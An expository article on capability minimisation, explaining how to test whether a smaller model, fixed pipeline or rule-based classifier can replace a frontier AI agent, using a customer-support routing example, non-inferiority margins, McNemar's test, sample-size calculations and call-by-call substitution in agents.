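# Showing that a task does not need a more capable or more agentic AI system

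## What it means to show that a task does not need a stronger system

Capability minimisation is the practice of giving a task to the least capable and least autonomous computer system that does it well enough. It became a practical concern once companies began selling access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A programmer can now send almost any job involving text to such a model and get a usable result the same afternoon, so it is easy to skip asking whether the job needed that much capability. To find out, the programmer can run a weaker system on the same job, such as a smaller model, a program with a fixed sequence of steps, or a list of ordinary rules, and measure how much worse the results are.

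### One task, four systems

A company might receive a few thousand customer messages a day. Each message has to reach the right queue: billing, refunds, technical support or general questions.

The company could hand this to an agent that runs on a frontier language model. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and that skill is enough to answer questions, write code or label a message. In an agent, the model's output determines which step or tool comes next, instead of an order that someone wrote beforehand. The agent might look up the customer's account, search old tickets or issue the refund.

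A simpler design keeps the frontier model but drops the agent. An ordinary program sends the model each message and the names of the four queues, gets one name back and files the message there. This is a fixed pipeline, in which a programmer sets the order of steps in advance and the model runs only at set points, known as call sites. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* calls this kind of system a "workflow" and distinguishes it from an "agent". It gives the routing of customer queries as a typical workflow and adds that a more traditional classifier can also do the sorting.

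A small model that the company trains for this one job, on messages its staff have already sorted, would be lighter still. "Small" has no settled meaning. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, counts a language model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) met that definition.

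The company could instead use a conventional algorithm, a procedure in which a person wrote every step. For example, a rule could send any message containing "money back" to refunds. It would miss a customer who writes "I'd rather not pay for this", but it would miss that wording every time, and anyone could read the rule and see why.

These designs differ in capability and autonomy, which people tend to confuse. Capability is the difficulty and variety of the problems a system can solve. Autonomy is how much the system decides about the course of the work, rather than a person or a fixed program deciding it beforehand. The frontier model inside the pipeline has high capability and almost no autonomy, since all it can do there is name a queue. A small model running in a loop with access to the refund system has modest capability and plenty of autonomy.

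The difference matters when something goes wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar scenario. An agent sorts support tickets and calls internal tools to fetch account details. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without much review and grants it broad access. An attacker who takes over the component can then use the agent to reach sensitive account functions, and from there get into neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Using a smaller model in the same agent would not have fixed any of these vulnerabilities, but using a classifier that has no tools and only returns one of four words would have avoided them.

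### The claim in full

"The small model works just as well" is not yet something anyone can test. The full claim has more parts: for this population of inputs, by this score and within this tolerated loss, the substitute is no worse than the reference system. The reference system is the stronger one, already in use or under proposal. The substitute is whatever would take its place. In symbols,

$$Q_P(S) > Q_P(R) - \delta$$

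where $P$ is the population of inputs, $Q_P$ is the average score over that population, $S$ is the substitute, $R$ is the reference system and $\delta$ is the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that would still count as "no worse". If the frontier model files 94 messages in 100 correctly and the company can live with losing 2 points, the substitute's true accuracy has to be above 92 per cent.

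Each term in that line can be wrong without anyone noticing. A test on last spring's English messages doesn't cover Spanish messages or messages sent the week after a product recall. Plain accuracy counts a fraud report misrouted to general questions the same as a billing question misrouted to refunds, though the company probably considers the first error worse.

The margin is the easiest part to fudge, even in good faith. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares compressed versions of code-writing models on 542 programming tasks. In one comparison a model with 3 billion parameters stands in for one with 7 billion, and it counts as non-inferior if the lower end of a 90 per cent interval for the difference stays above minus 3 points, or about 16 tasks. The authors state that they chose the 3 points after seeing the data. That is honest, and it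 does weaken the verdict, because anyone looking at a gap of 2 points can settle on a margin of 3. The analysis is delicate in other ways too. A further test of the compressed versions, with a correction for testing several model sizes at once, gave p-values of 0.051 at two of the sizes, a hair on the wrong side of the customary 0.05. (The p-value here is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the compressed version really were worse by the whole margin.)

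*Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026) studies a task closer to the support desk's. It compares three small language models as the classifier that first handles incoming requests, using identical hardware and the same material, and then runs a randomised experiment on synthetic traffic. The pass criteria were registered in advance, as they should be. However, although each arm of the experiment had 400 trials, the effective sample for accuracy was only 60, so a single misfiled message moves the result by 1.7 points, almost all of a 2-point margin.

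Even a well-specified score does not show exactly what a new system has preserved from the old one. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers, mostly about general language models replacing specialised ones. Rezaee objects that "replacement" covers several claims that are not equivalent. A new system can reproduce the old one's outputs while computing them differently, or match its accuracy without matching its robustness. It can also call the old system as a tool, in which case the old system is still in use. The same caution applies in the other direction, when a weaker system replaces a stronger one. If a keyword list ties with a frontier model on last month's messages, that shows equal accuracy on those messages, but not on others.

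Requiring a substitute to be "no worse than the reference system" is also a choice of standard. If the company knows that it needs 95 per cent accuracy, it can test the substitute against that number without using the frontier model. Usually nobody knows the number, so the system in use becomes the standard, and how well it was set up matters. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters rival frontier models at relation extraction, which means identifying how the people or things in a text are related. The small models were trained for the task, while the frontier models worked "zero-shot", from instructions with no examples. This is the relevant comparison for a company that uses its frontier model this way, but it doesn't show that the small models would match a frontier model set up with equal effort.

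### Why one success settles more than many failures

A task does not need a frontier model if at least one weaker system can do it within the margin, so one working example proves the claim. To prove that the task does need a frontier model, we would have to rule out every weaker system that anyone could build, including those nobody has thought of. Failed attempts can support that conclusion, but no number of them can prove it.

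Rezaee's review contains a good example of each half. Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three widely cited forecasting systems. The resulting systems were orders of magnitude smaller and matched or beat the originals. This shows that those systems did not need a language model for those forecasting benchmarks, and the conclusion does not depend on any theory of what language models can do with time series.

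Fatemi and colleagues gave a language model questions about graphs (networks of points and links). They held the model, the graph and the task fixed and changed only how the graph was written out as text. Accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A team that had tried only the worst format would have concluded that the model could not do the job. A clumsy prompt or too few training examples can mislead a team in the same way, so a small model's poor result is mostly evidence about how the team set it up.

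Failed attempts to use a weaker system are still some evidence that the task needs a stronger one. If several competent teams have tried in different ways and all fallen well short, it is reasonable to stop looking for a while. But that conclusion goes out of date quickly. The NVIDIA paper notes that SmolLM2, a family of models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. If a substitute failed in 2024, it is worth trying again with current systems.

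A successful result holds only for the population and the score used in the test. It shows that a stronger system is not needed, which is a weaker claim than that a stronger system would do no better. The NVIDIA paper raises an objection to its own position, roughly that under the scaling laws (the regularities by which language models improve as they grow) a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation at any task that uses general language. Even if that is entirely true, the large model may be only half a point better, and a company with a 2-point margin does not need the extra half point. The objection is stronger where the score misses something, such as the rare, strangely worded message that broad knowledge of the world helps to decode and that barely affects an average.

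### From least privilege to bounded intelligence

The oldest version of the idea is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set down in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires, so that an accident or error does limited damage. At the time there was little else to limit, because a program could do only what its author had written and the machine permitted. Language models also have abilities that nobody explicitly programmed, and permissions alone don't describe those.

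Early writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, moved the idea from permissions to thinking, and is roughly where ability itself began to be treated as something to limit. Arbital's *Minimality principle*, also called the "Principle of Least Everything", is about the first artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level ability across the board. It starts from the premise that any increase in such a machine's power adds danger. The machine should therefore carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next such machines from destroying the world. The safest plan is the one that requires the least dangerous cognition, even if another plan involves fewer physical steps that look risky. So a designer might let routine operations search for strategies only within one field, and make a search across all fields a rare event that programmers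 can see and have to approve. The stakes are far higher than in a support queue, and the argument rests on a premise of extreme danger that does not hold for a classifier.

Security practitioners have a related rule about autonomy. In December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a list of the main security risks of agents from the software-security organisation OWASP. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the framework introduces a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the minimum autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further. For repetitive tasks, they want organisations to consider a full range of lower-risk solutions, including getting rid of low-value processes altogether.

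The NVIDIA paper makes an engineering case for small models in agents and hardly mentions danger. It claims that they are powerful enough, suit the work better, and are cheaper. Its central argument is that an agent uses only a small part of what its language model can do. Long prompts and surrounding code restrict a general model to a narrow routine, so a small model trained for that routine should suffice. Much of the output also has to fit one exact format that other software can read, and a small model that has learned a single format is less likely to deviate from it. The paper also outlines a procedure for converting an agent piece by piece. The argument is plausible, but the evidence that small models are powerful enough is largely scores on general benchmarks. Matching a larger model at commonsense reasoning doesn't establish that a small model can replace it for a particular task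 within an agent.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities combines these strands by separating three properties of an AI system: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at the task). The systems that are hardest to control have all three. More than a hundred contributors from 13 countries worked on the document, around a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It gives AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system that is highly intelligent in one domain but has no autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A future car that drove better than any human would have both autonomy and intelligence, but the document describes the risk of losing control over it as negligible because it could only drive.

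The document then proposes a line of research for each property. For autonomy, it proposes sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can access. For generality, it proposes "machine unlearning", which is meant to suppress a model's abilities in chosen dangerous fields. For intelligence, it observes that people often use the most advanced systems for simple requests, such as looking up a fact or summarising a text, and it calls for ways to match a system's intelligence to the difficulty and danger of each use. Considering danger as well as difficulty goes beyond the engineering case, since a powerful system can be a bad choice even for an easy task. But the document presents this matching as a research priority and gives no method for finding out how much intelligence a use requires. It also concedes that current ways of avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive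 in practice.

For the support desk, "capability" covers both generality and intelligence, but the distinction still matters. A trained four-way classifier may sort messages as well as a frontier model, in which case replacing the frontier model with the classifier loses nearly all of the generality but almost no intelligence at the task.

### Why people want the weaker system

Companies mostly want a small model because it is cheaper. According to the NVIDIA paper, serving a model of 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation as serving one of 7 billion. A company can also run a small model on its own hardware, which keeps customer messages on its own systems.

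Engineers seem to discover late that predictability is a reason to choose a simpler system. *Building an internal agent*, about work at the company Imprint, describes an initial conviction that a language model with tools could handle workflows of any complexity, which gave way to the view that some problems are "vastly simpler, cheaper, and faster to solve with software". Anthropic likewise advises developers to look for the simplest solution, which may mean no agent at all, and warns that an agent's errors can compound from step to step. This advice carries some weight because Anthropic sells the stronger systems. For multi-step systems, its *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* also recommends beginning with the simplest pattern, by default a plain sequence.

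Safety is a motive in the security guidance and the alignment writing, but the studies rarely measure it. The study of compressed coding models reports energy per solved task. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* weighs accuracy against model size and response time on consumer hardware. Researchers have run most substitution studies to save money or time, and the results don't support a conclusion about safety without further argument.

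Part of the reason is that a cost study measures how the substitute does on ordinary traffic, whereas much of the danger comes from rare and hostile messages, such as a complaint containing a prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Average accuracy reveals almost nothing about how the substitute handles those messages. The other part is that cutting costs doesn't require replacing the frontier agent completely. Sending nine messages in ten to a small model saves most of the money, but the tenth still goes to the frontier agent with all of its permissions, and an attacker can try to write a message that gets sent there.

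## Designing a test that can show a substitute is no worse

Before the support-desk company can replace its frontier model with a small classifier, it has to run both on the same messages, mark the answers and show that the classifier's score is lower by less than the margin, if it is lower at all. Many of the possible mistakes come before the statistical analysis, in choosing the messages, the marking rules and the version of the frontier model to compare against.

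### Choosing the cases

The test cases should be drawn at random from the system's own logs, over a period long enough to include weekly peaks in demand and rare events such as product recalls. Public test sets can hide a failure, though they are large and already labelled. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint chose a new language model for a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. On HotpotQA, a public set of general-knowledge questions, the accuracy of Amazon's Nova Micro was about 1.3 percentage points lower than the old model's, a gap small enough to be noise. On Verint's own customer-service questions, the gap was 9.3 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.6 to 15.9.

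A purely random sample contains few examples of anything rare. The usual remedy is to sample each kind of message separately, take extra from the rare kinds, and then weight the results by real traffic:

$$Q = \sum_k w_k q_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of traffic that is of kind $k$ and $q_k$ is the score on that kind. Suppose the classifier gets 96 per cent of billing messages right, 94 per cent of refund requests, 90 per cent of technical questions and 70 per cent of general ones. The plain average is 87.5 per cent. If the four kinds make up 50, 25, 20 and 5 per cent of the traffic, the weighted accuracy is 93 per cent, and that is the figure to set against the frontier model's.

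The test should include some cases where the only right answer is to decline. People send support desks blank messages and complaints about other companies' products, and a classifier trained only on messages from the four queues will assign these to one of those queues. In the home-automation system of *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026), the invalid requests name devices that belong to another installation, so a wrong answer operates real hardware.

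The share of examples whose correct answer is "none" affects the score. In TACRED, one of the data sets in the relation-extraction study *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, 78.6 per cent of the examples express none of the listed relations, so a program that always answered "none" would be 78.6 per cent accurate. The study's main score therefore leaves "none" out of the classes it averages, but still counts an error when a model reports a relation that isn't there or misses a real one.

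Real messages can also contain a shortcut. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) compared ways of picking out posts about anxiety from Reddit posts on four mental-health conditions. Each post's label is the forum where it appeared, and 69.3 per cent of the anxiety posts contain the word "anxiety" or a close variant. A 3-billion-parameter model that Huynh and Pham trained for the task had an F1 score of 0.812, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, given only instructions, had 0.806. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses anxiety posts or flags other posts by mistake.

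Huynh and Pham then deleted the names of the conditions from every post. The small trained model's score dropped to 0.559, far below that of GPT-5.6-luna, which dropped to 0.720. An early-warning service is most useful to people who have not yet named their condition, and this second comparison better reflects how the models would perform for them.

Whoever tunes the substitute must not see the test cases, so the team needs a separate development set for training, writing prompts and choosing between versions. Huynh and Pham removed posts that appeared in more than one part of their data, and used the test set only once, after finishing every model. At a support desk, near-duplicates are a harder problem, because one customer may write five times about the same refund. All five messages should go in the same set, and they provide less evidence than five independent cases would. *Beyond Point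 Estimates* (2026) shows how to test for non-inferiority when the data are clustered like this.

### Marking the answers

The marking rule can affect a test score more than the choice of model does. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the filter that picks the final answer out of a model's text, and the score for the same outputs on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent.

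The company should write down its scoring rule before the test, including how it will count an answer that names no queue. GPT-5.6-luna returned no valid label for 15.1 per cent of the original posts, and Huynh and Pham counted those as wrong. That is fair if the surrounding program would fail on such an answer, but harsh if the program could ask again, so it helps to report the rate of invalid answers separately.

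Serious errors need a separate score. GPT-5.6-luna had a respectable result on anxiety but an F1 of 0.45 on suicidal ideation, the category in which a miss matters most. The support desk could set one limit for overall accuracy and another for missed fraud reports, and require the classifier to meet both. Some other errors are harmless. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing*, the label decides which model will handle a request, so a wrong label doesn't matter if it still leads to the right tier of model.

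Verint counted "I don't know" separately from wrong answers. It preferred an "I don't know" to a confident mistake, but too many would make the service useless. When Casey and colleagues had software rewrite the prompt for one of the candidate models, the model made fewer errors on Verint's own questions, partly because it declined to answer more often.

If another language model grades the answers, someone has to check its grading. On Verint's own questions, the company's best automatic grader accepted 37.5 per cent of the answers that human assessors had judged wrong, compared with 10 per cent on HotpotQA. Casey and colleagues used the human judgements to correct the comparison and widen its uncertainty intervals to account for the grader's unreliability.

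The margin also has to be set before anyone sees a result, and it should be based on the consequences of an error. On 3,000 messages a day, a 2-point drop in accuracy sends 60 more messages to the wrong queue. If a clerk needs two minutes to redirect each one, that adds two hours of work a day, which the company can compare with what the substitute saves.

Verint in effect used a margin of zero. It dropped every model whose interval for the change in correctness included negative values, so a candidate had to look better than the old model, not just as good. This eliminated Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose interval on the company's questions ran from 4.75 points worse to 5.97 points better. Gemma would have passed on correctness with a 5-point margin.

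Few people state a margin in advance. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (a copy that stores its parameters less precisely to save space) was as good as the original. None of the claims came with a declared margin.

### Agreement and correctness

Counting how often the classifier gives the same answer as the frontier model requires no marking, but it measures imitation rather than accuracy. A classifier that copied every answer, including the mistakes, would have a perfect agreement rate. Suppose the frontier model is right on 94 per cent of messages and the classifier agrees with it on 95 per cent. The classifier's accuracy could be anywhere from 89 per cent, if every disagreement falls on a message the frontier model got right, to 99 per cent, if every disagreement corrects one of the frontier model's mistakes.

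Two models with the same accuracy can still disagree on many questions. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Across the whole collection, the typical share of questions whose mark changed was about five times the typical change in the score. A support desk might care about this even when the average doesn't change, because some customers' messages that used to arrive no longer will.

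Agreement can still save marking. When both systems choose the same queue for a message, they are both right or both wrong, so that message cannot affect the difference in their accuracy. A company that only wants to know this difference can mark just the messages on which the systems disagree, perhaps 50 out of 500, ideally without telling the marker which system gave which answer.

According to *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), removing cases on which both models get the same mark does not weaken a statistical test for a difference between them. But a company that removes these cases does not learn how accurate either system is, and does not see the messages that both get wrong.

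### Choosing the comparator

Huynh and Pham also tested a second frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 0.846 on the original posts. Their trained 3-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.6-luna by 0.6 points but lost to Claude Sonnet 5 by 3.4. With a 2-point margin, and ignoring sampling error, the claim that the small model is "no worse than a frontier model" would hold only if the comparison were with GPT-5.6-luna.

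To save money, Huynh and Pham ran the frontier models on only 5,000 of the 9,167 test posts, so a gap of 0.6 points means very little. A 110-million-parameter model previously trained on mental-health text scored 0.831, so the 3-billion-parameter model was a poor choice of substitute whichever frontier model it had to match.

The comparator's settings matter as much as which model it is. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, a trained model with half a billion parameters averaged 0.83 across seven general data sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged only 0.66, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better at 0.69. The frontier models could write at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and ran at their default effort, which for GPT-5.4 meant no extended reasoning before the answer. The study calls the token limit non-binding because the labels are short, which they are, but 64 tokens leave little room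 to work through an awkward sentence before giving a label.

The study also marked an answer wrong if its wording differed slightly from the official label, which favours a model that has seen those labels many thousands of times in training. The best small models had two worked examples in the prompt and the frontier models had none, but this does not explain the gap, because a 3-billion-parameter model without examples still averaged 0.82. Training on the task clearly helped a great deal, but it is unclear how much of the lead would remain against a frontier model with reasoning switched on and a decent prompt.

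Changing the prompt can change a model's score by more than most margins. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks, using a standard prompt and then better ones. The best prompting method raised the average score of Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, by 12.6 points, and that of o3 Mini, a model built to reason before it answers, by 2.3. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, Qwen3 4B trailed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 by almost 20 points with the standard prompt. With the best prompt for each, both scored about 68.5 per cent, so a team that tested only the standard prompt would have rejected a substitute that worked.

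Uneven effort can also favour the substitute, if a team spends weeks refining the small model's prompt and gives the frontier model a first draft. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studies embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and sorting. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults was enough to change the ranking. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that tuning the prompts changed which model ranked first, and recommends tuning them for every model before comparing the models.

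Putting equal effort into both prompts need not take a huge amount of work. Aali and colleagues found that most of the gain came from asking the model to reason step by step, and that automatic prompt optimisers added almost nothing to the average after that. At Verint, the prompt written for the old model carried over surprisingly well, although Qwen3-32B needed some examples of the required format before its output was usable. A reasonable rule is to give both systems the same development examples, number of attempts and working hours, and to finalise both prompts before looking at the test set.

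### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Once both systems have answered the same $n$ cases, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Substitute right** | both right | only the substitute right (share $c$) |
| **Substitute wrong** | only the reference right (share $b$) | both wrong |

The cases in the $b$ and $c$ cells are discordant, and only they tell the two systems apart. The observed loss is $d = b - c$. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, asks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would explain. If the systems were equally accurate, each discordant case would be like a coin toss. The exact version of the test works out how often fair coins would give a split at least this lopsided. For larger samples there is a shortcut,

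$$\chi^2 = \frac{n(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 counts as a significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level.

A test is much more sensitive when it compares the two systems case by case. Kübler and colleagues compressed parts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and lost 0.79 points of accuracy. They could not distinguish this loss from noise when they treated the two runs as separate samples, but comparing the runs case by case gave a p-value of about 0.00002.

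A significance test such as McNemar's starts from the assumption that there is no difference and looks for evidence against it. With few cases, it rarely finds enough. In the front-door routing study, Qwen-2.5-3B labelled 47 of 60 requests correctly and Phi-3.5-mini 43. Exactly one model was right on 20 of the requests, Qwen on 12 and Phi on 8, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.503. The study rightly calls this insufficient evidence to distinguish the models, not proof that they are equivalent. With 60 cases, one model could be a good deal worse than the other without the test detecting it.

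To support the claim that a substitute is no worse, the burden of proof has to go the other way. With $L$ for the true loss and $\delta$ for the margin, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: L \ge \delta \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: L < \delta$$

The starting assumption $H_0$ is now that the substitute is unacceptably worse, and the data have to overturn it. For paired cases, that means calculating the largest loss that is still plausible:

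$$U = d + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{b+c-d^2}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the observed loss, and 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5 per cent in one tail of a normal curve. If $U$ is below $\delta$, the substitute passes. A substitute whose true loss sits exactly at the margin would pass about one time in twenty. For Phi-3.5-mini against Qwen-2.5-3B, $U$ comes to about 19 points. (The formula is an approximation and gets rough with so few cases, but no refinement would rescue that one.)

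Equivalence is the stricter claim that the substitute is neither worse nor better by more than the margin. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and the other to rule out a gain that large. Passing both means that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tests whether a model with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-4o mini are equivalent at adjusting sound, using listeners' ratings on a five-point scale and a margin of 0.25 points. The mean ratings differed by 0.115, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The whole interval is within the margin, so the two models count as equivalent. It also excludes zero, so there is probably a small difference between them, but the test allows for differences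 smaller than the margin.

*NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, has more cases of this kind. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages on McNemar's test, but all four differences were within the study's 10-point equivalence margin. That margin may suit a puzzle benchmark, but at the support desk a 10-point drop would mean 300 more misfiled messages a day.

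For a cheaper substitute, non-inferiority is normally the right test, since nobody minds if it turns out better.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose the company tests its classifier on 500 messages with a 3-point margin. The two systems differ in correctness on 8 per cent of the messages, and the classifier's observed loss is 1 point, so $b$ is 4.5 per cent and $c$ is 3.5 per cent. (That is 22.5 messages against 17.5, which no real test would produce, but the percentages are easier to follow.) Then

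$$U = 0.01 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.08 - 0.0001}{500}} \approx 0.031$$

The largest plausible loss is about 3.1 points, so the company has not shown that the classifier is good enough. It has not found a significant difference either, since McNemar's statistic for the same data is 0.625, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

This outcome is common. In 69 per cent of the comparisons in the larger, older part of Singh's collection, the data were not enough to establish either equivalence within 2 points or a difference.

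At the same rates, about 541 messages would be enough to pass. But 541 is a poor number to plan for, because the observed loss will not land exactly on the true one. If the true loss is 1 point, about half of all samples will show a larger loss, and the test will fail about half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, the company needs

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(b+c-L^2)}{(\delta - L)^2}$$

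or about 1,235 messages. The extra 0.842 provides the 80 per cent chance, which statisticians call the power of the test. The table below applies the formula to some other plans.

| Margin | True loss | Cases needed if 8% are discordant | Cases needed if 17% are discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | none | 550 | 1,170 |
| 3 points | 1 point | 1,235 | 2,630 |
| 2 points | none | 1,240 | 2,630 |
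| 2 points | 1 point | 4,940 | 10,500 |

The number of test cases needed depends mostly on the gap between the margin and the true loss, because halving that gap quadruples the number. It also depends on how often one system is right where the other is wrong. Singh finds that the difficulty of the questions matters much less than one might expect. In a comparison of compressed models with their originals, MMLU, a broad exam, typically needs 2,164 questions for a 2-point margin. The harder GPQA needs only 749, because the compressed models change fewer of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

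Singh's figures use the formula above with a true loss of zero, which is correct for non-inferiority. A two-sided equivalence test can fail in either direction, so the same number of cases gives it about 60 per cent power, and reaching 80 per cent takes nearly 40 per cent more cases. A substitute also usually differs more from its reference system than a compressed copy does from its original. Singh's typical discordant share is 12 per cent, while the two routing models differed on a third of their cases. A company can estimate its own share from a pilot run on development cases before fixing $n$.

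The formulas assume that cases are sampled in proportion to traffic. If the company oversampled rare kinds of cases, it has to calculate the loss and its variance separately for each kind. It then adds up the losses, weighting each by that kind's share of traffic, and adds up the variances, weighting each by the square of that share.

### Rare, severe errors

Average loss is the wrong measure for an error that should almost never happen, such as sending a report of a stolen card to general questions. Even if the company sees no such failures in a test, the true failure rate may be above zero. If that rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives $p \approx 3/n$, the rule of three. No failures in 3,000 cases therefore means, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. At 3,000 messages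 a day, that still allows about three severe errors a day. If the test had only 500 cases, the limit would be about 18 a day.

The denominator for a classifier's miss rate on fraud is the number of fraud reports in the sample, not the total number of messages. If 1 message in 100 reports fraud, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 fraud reports. A classifier that catches all 30 could still miss around 10 per cent of all fraud reports. To get that possible miss rate down to 1 per cent, the company needs about 300 fraud reports and no misses, which probably means searching old records for them.

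The rule also assumes that future messages will resemble the sample, but an attacker can write one that doesn't. A limit on the overall rate doesn't guarantee anything about a particular message. Per-decision certificates, a tool for systems that escalate doubtful cases, are meant to provide that kind of guarantee.

### Two tests in practice

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* gets most of the statistics right. It compared a 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one on 542 tasks. The small model solved 366, including 48 that the large one did not, and the large model solved 363, including 45 that the small one did not. The formula for $U$ then gives 2.4 points, the same limit that the study reports from a different method. McNemar's test finds no significant difference (p = 0.836), but this limit supports a stronger conclusion than that.

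The weakness is that the 3-point margin was chosen late. The study justifies it as smaller than 5.2 points, the smallest improvement seen when moving from 3 to 7 billion parameters at the same level of compression. It also checks that its main verdicts would be the same for any margin between 2.6 and 3.1 points. That is somewhat reassuring, but the range is narrow, and a company that could tolerate only 2 points would have to reject the substitute. The sample was also small for the purpose. With 17 per cent of the tasks discordant, a substitute as good as the original would have had only about an even chance of passing at 3 points.

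The result also depends on the comparator, because the 7-billion-parameter model in this pair was the most heavily compressed version in the study. A less compressed version of the same model solved 403 tasks, a score 6.8 points higher than the small model's, and that difference was significant even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. So the result holds for someone whose computer has room for only a 3-gigabyte file, which is the case the study set out to test, but it doesn't show that a 3-billion-parameter model can replace a 7-billion-parameter one in general.

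The front-door routing study pre-registered absolute criteria. To be viable, a model had to choose the correct label out of six at least 85 per cent of the time and answer 95 per cent of requests within 2,000 milliseconds.

| Model | Accuracy | Time within which 95% of requests finished |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 51.8% | 1,541 ms |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 79.3% | 1,170 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.0% | 2,295 ms |

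None of them passed, including DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. If the criteria had been open to revision, someone could have argued afterwards that 79 per cent was good enough for a router that costs almost nothing to run. Because the criteria were registered in advance, the study had to report a failure.

The conclusion that no current model reaches 85 per cent on this task goes too far. The 400 requests to each model were repeats of the same 60 cases, and with only 60 cases, an observed accuracy of 83 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from the low 70s to about 90 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 missed the accuracy criterion by 2 points, so its true accuracy could be above or below 85 per cent.

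The labels are also a problem. One author wrote and labelled all 60 cases alone, and most of Qwen-2.5-3B's errors in the study's first benchmark are on cases where the categories overlap, such as a request that mixes code with open-ended writing. According to the study, 85 per cent may be close to the rate at which two people would agree on these labels. If so, even a competent human might not have passed.

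## Using a smaller model for one step at a time

A message sorter makes one model call per message, so testing that call also tests the whole system. An agent that handles refunds makes several kinds of call. One might copy the order number from the customer's message, another compare the complaint with the refund policy, and another write the reply. If the company replaces the frontier model with a smaller one in every call at once and the results get worse, it knows that some call needed the stronger model, but not which one. The easy reaction is to put the frontier model back everywhere, even for copying order numbers.

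Testing each call site separately gives a more useful answer. The kind of call is usually clear from its place in the program, so developers can set a fixed model for each call site without adding software to estimate how hard each message is. However, an unusually hard message still goes to the small model if it arrives at an easy call site.

### Converting an agent call by call

The NVIDIA position paper, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, outlines a procedure for this:

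1. Log the agent's model calls, apart from its conversation with the user. The team encrypts the log and limits who can read it.
2. Clean the data by removing personal and confidential details, so that a model trained on one customer's messages cannot reveal them to another.
3. Cluster the calls. Software groups similar prompts and actions, and each group becomes a candidate task, such as summarising one type of document.
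4. Choose one or more small models for each task, based on their abilities, benchmark scores, licences and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each model, which means training it further on logged examples of its task, possibly including the large model's outputs.
6. Repeat as new data comes in and usage changes.

The paper's rule of thumb is that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough for fine-tuning. At 3,000 messages a day, the support desk would collect 10,000 examples of a call made once per message in four days. The procedure's six steps don't include comparing the new model with the old one on calls kept out of training. That comparison belongs between steps 5 and 6.

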